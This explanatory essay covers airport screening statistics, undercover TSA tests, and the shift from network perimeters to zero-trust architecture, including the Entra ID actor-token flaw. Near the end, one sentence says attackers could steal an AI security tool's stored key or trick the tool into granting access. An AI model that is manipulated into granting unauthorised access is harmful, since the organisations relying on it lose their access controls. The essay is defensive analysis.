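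These figures imply a crowd of 75,000 and one terrorist per ten million spectators. They also treat "99.9% accurate" as two separate rates: the system flags 99.9% of terrorists and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The share of alarms that are correct is then:

P(terrorist | alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of terrorists in the crowd (one in ten million), d is the detection rate (0.999) and f is the false alarm rate (0.001). With these values, about one alarm in 10,000 is correct. Schneier expects the guards to conclude that the system is always wrong and ignore it. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

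In Crooked Timber's *surveillance technology* (2005), a reader quotes Schneier's airport version, which assumes 99.99% accuracy and the same share of terrorists, and still produces 1,000 false alarms for each real terrorist. Mann makes a similar calculation for Boston's Logan airport but confuses two rates. He takes a manufacturer's figure of 0.68% as the share of the software's matches that are wrong, then applies it to all 25 million passengers to get 170,000 false alarms a year. That number is right only if the software wrongly flags 0.68% of innocent passengers. If only 0.68% of its matches were wrong, nearly every alarm would be correct.

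Schneier's arithmetic is sound, but the system could still be useful. Officers could handle 75 alarms per game if they could settle each one in a minute by comparing the photograph with the person. If they cleared 99% of the innocent people this way, fewer than one per game, on average, would face a longer interview. The system is useful only if this check is quick and officers keep taking it seriously after thousands of false alarms. It also needs photographs of the people it is meant to catch, and Roth points out that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence agencies.

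Schneier later softened his view of security theater. In a 2007 essay about the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies, he accepted that reassuring anxious parents can be worth the money, even though abductions are so rare that the bracelets prevent little. The first chapter of *Beyond Fear* already grants that people need to feel secure to live well, so his view changed less than it seems. Reassurance still does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are.

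### What tests of airport layers found

In 2015 undercover testers tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints. Screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests, according to officials cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

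A former TSA administrator had excused earlier failures by calling the testers "super terrorists" who knew the screeners' exact procedures. Roth told Congress that the auditors in his office's 2015 tests had no special knowledge or training. They found the same problems at all eight airports, with failures of technology, procedure and people, and "layers of security simply missing".

In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, the TSA replied that the tests had covered only one part of its work and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth rejected this defense, saying that the testers had examined the checkpoint as a whole and that it would be misleading to deny that the results reflected aviation security in general. He seems to go too far, because a checkpoint test can't measure cockpit doors or the work of intelligence agencies. But the TSA was assuming that its other layers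 worked, and Roth had evidence that some did not. When the TSA sent randomly chosen passengers through faster lanes without assessing their risk, the extra safeguards meant to compensate were often absent.

Screeners did somewhat better in 2017, when a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". Neither result measures deterrence. A terrorist who doesn't know the failure rate may stay away from a checkpoint that would probably have let him through, but news reports about the tests make him less likely to stay away.

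In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security stopped requiring passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints. The rule went back to December 2001, when passengers and crew stopped Richard Reid from blowing up a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes. The department cited better technology and its other layers of security as reasons for the change. The rule may have become redundant, but the public can't check, because the results that would show how well the remaining layers detect explosives are classified.

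## From guarded perimeters to zero trust

In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had set up the gateway between AT&T's private network and the early internet, called his design "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". He was warning that an attacker who got past the gateway, or who already worked for AT&T, would meet little resistance inside. Security specialists use the term "lateral movement" for an intruder's progress from the first compromised machine to others in the same network.

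*The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the argument that followed. Critics objected that many organizations kept adding products at the boundary while letting anyone inside reach almost everything, though few critics thought firewalls useless. However many of these products an organization had, none added a layer of defense against lateral movement by an attacker already inside.

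Experts at a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, saw firewalls partly as a reaction to the difficulty of configuring many machines securely. The NSA may have favored defenses at the network boundary in 2000 for the same reason. The workshop's report also recorded the worry that firewalls encourage people to neglect security behind them.

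### Why location became a poor guide

Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at the drug company AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the company had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter. Its firewall had about 2,500 undocumented rules, and he didn't know what they were for. He compared such a perimeter to a sieve that keeps out the "lumps", such as amateur hackers.

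Companies also opened their perimeters to business partners. Oil companies, for example, needed data from seismic survey firms, and some of their employees worked at other companies' premises. Remote work and cloud services then moved staff and data outside the perimeter. Honest employees now connected from home, and a thief with an employee's password could appear to be inside the perimeter.

In 2003 Simmonds and other security chiefs, mostly based in Britain, founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. They called their program "de-perimeterization". *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005), written for the forum, criticized arranging security as "concentric walls or layers" around a private network. This arrangement assumed that an organization owns the infrastructure it uses and that every user belongs to some organization. A freelancer who works from home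 on a client's data, stored on a rented server, fits neither assumption.

The forum borrowed its favorite analogy from Jon Measham, a researcher at Britain's Royal Mail. Some cash machines hold their banknotes in a canister that sprays them with ink if a thief breaks it open. The thief can't spend the inked notes, so the bank needs less armor around the machine and can put it in more places. Encryption similarly keeps a thief from reading stolen files, with the advantage that the owner can still read his own copy.

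The Jericho Forum published eleven "commandments" in 2007. They allow boundary firewalls to remain as basic protection but require individual systems and data to be able to protect themselves, since an asset is generally easier to protect from close by. Scott Bradner, a Network World columnist, thought the commandments did a good job of covering "an enlightened view of security in depth", so he took the forum to be improving layered defense rather than abandoning it. The forum closed in October 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) declared its mission accomplished.

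### Zero trust gets its name

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave the idea the name it still has, "zero trust". Firewalls of the time came with one port labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted". In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) proposed treating both as untrusted. He set out three rules: secure every connection wherever it comes from, give each user only the access the job requires, and inspect and log all traffic, including traffic inside the network.

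His main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to clients' passwords and sold credit reports to a criminal group for $60 each. He also gave the group a laptop that downloaded reports automatically and kept working for about two years after he left the job in 2000. The thieves stole about 30,000 identities. The bureaus never noticed the fraud, but Ford's credit company, one of their customers, found it by checking its bills.

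The case supports Kindervag's rules but is weaker evidence against perimeters. The passwords were valid, and changing them when Cummings left might have ended the scheme without any new architecture. A device check could also have blocked the laptop if the bureaus had kept a list of their clients' machines.

Kindervag credits the Jericho Forum in a footnote. Spencer and Pizio find little in his work that was technically new. They also point out that he rewrites history by presenting the chewy center as something a generation of professionals had wanted, when Cheswick had coined the phrase to describe a problem. They think the new name succeeded because it gave vendors a way to sell the technology. In *Zero Trust at 15*, Kindervag (2025) instead calls zero trust "the strategy that refused to become a product".

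Google showed that a large company could work this way. In 2014 its employees Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described BeyondCorp, a system that made internal applications reachable from the internet and based access on the user and the device. Being on the office network gave employees no extra privileges. Google could build much of this itself, including a detailed device inventory that many smaller organizations don't have.

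### How an access decision works

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, gives the standard description of zero trust. Suppose a payroll clerk opens the payroll program on her company laptop.

1. A software agent on the laptop sends her request to the system that controls access. The payroll server accepts no direct connections.
2. The system checks her identity, preferably with a second factor such as a hardware token as well as her password. It also checks the laptop. Is it one of the company's, and does it have the latest patches?
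3. The policy engine, the component that makes the decision, compares these facts with the rules for the payroll program. It may also consider the time, her location, her past behavior and reports of current attacks.
4. If the engine approves, a component called the policy administrator sets up an encrypted connection between her laptop and a gateway in front of the server. The gateway is the enforcement point, which opens and closes the connection.
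5. She gets the least privilege that her task requires. She may be able to read salaries but not change them, and she needs a separate decision for any other system.
6. The system logs the request and keeps watching. It can ask her to log in again, or cut the connection if the laptop turns out to be infected.

The engine can combine the checks in two ways, and the choice affects how many layers an attacker faces. Under a criteria-based rule, the request must pass every check. Under a score-based rule, the engine adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a correct login is worth 50 points, a known and healthy device 30, and normal behavior 20, and the payroll program requires 70. A thief who has the clerk's password and works from his own laptop during office hours scores 50 + 0 + 20 = 70, so he gets in without passing the device check. If the threshold were 80, he would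 need a known and healthy device, because the other two checks add up to only 70.

Rose and colleagues say scores have the advantage of adapting to changing conditions faster than fixed rules. They also prefer engines that take a user's recent history into account. If someone in the personnel department normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, such an engine can raise an alert when the number passes 100. An engine that evaluates each request separately would not raise this alert, because each request is permitted on its own.

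### One stolen password in two networks

Suppose an attacker tricks a warehouse clerk into typing her password into a fake login page. Her company guards its network perimeter but trusts users inside it. The attacker uses the password to log in to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which connects remote staff to the internal network. The firewall treats him as an employee. He scans the network, finds a file server with an unpatched flaw and takes it over. He finds an administrator's password stored there and uses it to open the payroll database.

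The company could have stopped him without adopting zero trust. A second login factor on the VPN would probably have kept him out, and a patched file server would at least have delayed him. But the design required no further checks on him after the first login.

In a zero-trust network, the password alone should fail because the attacker's laptop isn't on the company's list. The system logs the failed attempt. He then infects the clerk's own laptop and waits for her to log in. Now the user and the device are both genuine, so unless something detects the infection, he can use the warehouse system as she does. He still can't get into the file server or the payroll database, and he may not even be able to see that they exist. To go further, he needs a flaw in a system the clerk is allowed to use or in the access controls.

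If the victim is a payroll clerk, neither network reliably protects the payroll records. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a personnel employee's credentials and work computer may still reach the employee database. The alert at 100 records would catch a thief who copies many records quickly, but one who copies 25 a day would have 1,000 after 40 working days without departing from the usual pattern.

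| What the attacker controls | Perimeter with a trusting interior | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|
| A warehouse clerk's password | Enters the network and can attack other machines | Refused, because the device is unknown |
| Her password and her laptop | Same as above | Reaches the warehouse system only |
| A payroll clerk's password and laptop | Reaches payroll and can attack other machines | Reaches payroll, but little else |

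The right-hand column assumes a gateway close to each system. Rose and colleagues write that zero trust "prevents" compromised accounts from moving laterally, but their own account shows that this is too strong. Some older systems can't work with individual gateways, so an organization may put one gateway in front of a whole data center. An intruder who gets past it may find another, smaller chewy center. Rose and colleagues compare such a zone to an airport's boarding area, where everyone past the checkpoint is trusted. Moving the checks closer to each system follows the same reasoning as Mann's suggestion to screen passengers at the gates.

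### The reversal at the NSA and the Pentagon

The Department of Defense changed its approach gradually after the 2000 guidance. In a later strategy, it planned to move away from relying on the perimeter to keep adversaries out and to adopt finer controls so that its networks would not be "soft on the inside" (Department of Defense, 2009). It listed several old habits to give up, including assuming that all users are friendly and leaving a device connected once it had been admitted. The same strategy still told network defenders to layer and strengthen their perimeters as a first line of defense.

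By February 2021 the language was much harsher. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) said that perimeter defenses with "multiple layers of disjointed security technologies" had proven unable to meet current needs, and it advised defenders to assume an adversary was already inside. In the same month the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, completed the Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Reference Architecture* (2021). It says the "classic perimeter/defense-in-depth cybersecurity strategy" has limited value against well-resourced adversaries and is ineffective against insiders.

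The slash equates perimeter defense with defense in depth, which is unfair to the guidance of 2000. The NSA's table listed the network boundary as a defense against only one of five classes of attack, and it gave insider attacks a separate row. The criticism does fit what many organizations built, as well as the part of the guidance that let designers relax checks on protected networks.

Adopting zero trust then became U.S. government policy. In May 2021 President Biden gave federal agencies 60 days to draw up plans for it. The Pentagon followed in November 2022 with its own strategy, which set a deadline of September 30, 2027 (the end of fiscal 2027) for completing the 91 activities that make up its "target level." In January 2026 the NSA began publishing implementation guidelines for organizations working toward that level.

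### Did the layers disappear or move?

The NSA and NIST texts mostly support the reading that zero trust replaces only the trusted interior and moves the layers of defense closer to the data. Some readers instead take the statements of 2021 to mean that zero trust replaces defense in depth.

The NSA tells designers to secure the critical data first and then every path to it, and to apply access policies everywhere, including the perimeter. Its example of a compromised supplier resembles the tampered payroll update described earlier. The program's limited privileges, the divisions within the network, the block on unapproved outside connections and the monitoring can each still contain the damage. The NSA described the same defense in depth around 2000, but the obstacles now surround the program as well as the network.

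Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to combine zero trust with perimeters for an indefinite period. They also observe that most definitions of zero trust still refer to some kind of perimeter, such as the "micro-perimeter" around a single system. Simmonds, by contrast, argued that once a perimeter has shrunk to protect one thing, "there is no more perimeter". The difference is largely one of wording, because an attacker who has taken over the warehouse clerk's laptop has to get past the payroll gateway in either case.

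The NSA's complaint about "disjointed" technologies is a more serious break with the past. The agency wants organizations to combine their tools into one "cohesive engine for cybersecurity decision-making". Analyzing login, device and network data together can reveal an attack that three separate tools would miss. But if the engine fails, the tools connected to it can fail too. The Department of Defense goes further and recommends integrated suites from one vendor over the best individual products, to reduce cost and risk. A suite may leave fewer gaps between products, but it also makes one supplier's mistake more likely to disable several layers at once.

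### When the identity system fails

Every request in a zero-trust network depends on the systems that identify users and decide what they may do. An attacker who controls the policy administrator in Rose and colleagues' design could approve connections that the rules forbid, and could learn from the stored rules which accounts are worth stealing. Rose and colleagues recommend careful configuration, monitoring and an audit of every change. These measures help against a careless or dishonest human administrator, but much less against a flaw in the product.

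The Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found such a flaw, CVE-2025-55241, in Microsoft's Entra ID, which many organizations use to identify their staff. He reported it in July 2025 and published the details that September. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users, but an older Microsoft interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. Someone with their own test account could therefore pose as any user at almost any other customer, including the administrators with the highest privileges.

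The customers' other protections would have done little to stop Mollema, because the tokens were exempt from the rules customers set for devices, locations and second factors. Reading a customer's user directory with the tokens left no record in that customer's logs, and changes were logged under the name of the administrator he was impersonating. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and said it had found no sign of abuse.

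In Schneier's terms this was a class break, because one technique worked against a huge number of organizations. It was also a shared weakness within each organization, like the administrator password that opened three layers at once. A customer with strong device checks, second factors and finely divided permissions could still have had them all fail at once. Files encrypted with keys that Entra ID didn't control and backups that its administrators couldn't delete would have been safer.

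Older networks had this dependence too, because they relied on central directories of users and shared key management. Zero trust sends more decisions through the identity system, so losing that system does more damage. The Jericho Forum had anticipated the problem in its tenth commandment, which requires independent control of permissions and keys. Without it, the Forum warned, there would always be "a weakest link at the top of the chain of trust". The commandment applies to administrators as well.

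The system can also fail by refusing everyone access. Rose and colleagues warn that an outage of the policy engine or administrator could stop an organization from working. Schneier would call such a network brittle, even if no data leaks. Running copies of these components in several places reduces the danger from a broken machine, but a faulty rule would spread to every copy. An emergency account that bypasses the engine would let people work again, but it would also give attackers another way in.

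Software agents add a newer risk. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that organizations were beginning to let AI and other automated tools manage security. Such a tool may prove its identity with only a stored key, while a human administrator would also need a second factor. An attacker could steal the key or trick the tool into granting access.

### How much has anyone measured?

The NSA expects a fully built zero-trust system to prevent, detect and contain intrusions "significantly faster and more effectively" than older designs, but it reports no measurements to support this. Rose and colleagues listed how attackers would respond to zero trust as one of the gaps in knowledge. The reasoning behind the design is good, since a stolen password that opens one system does less harm than one that opens a hundred. But nobody can work out the size of the benefit from that reasoning alone.

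The US Navy's Flank Speed service, which provides email, documents and other office software through Microsoft's cloud, is one of the better public cases. In 2024, after testers had attacked the service, the Pentagon announced that Flank Speed had reached the target level well before the deadline. That is stronger evidence than a vendor's claim or a survey in which managers rate their own progress. But a count of completed activities doesn't measure what share of attacks the service stops, or how it compares with the network it replaced. Tests of one customer's setup could also easily miss a flaw like the one Mollema found, which was in Microsoft's service rather than in a customer's configuration.

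A more useful test would be to give attackers the same stolen password and infected laptop in both kinds of network, then record how many systems they reached and how soon the defenders noticed. Testers could repeat it with a forged administrator identity to find out which layers still work when the identity system has failed.
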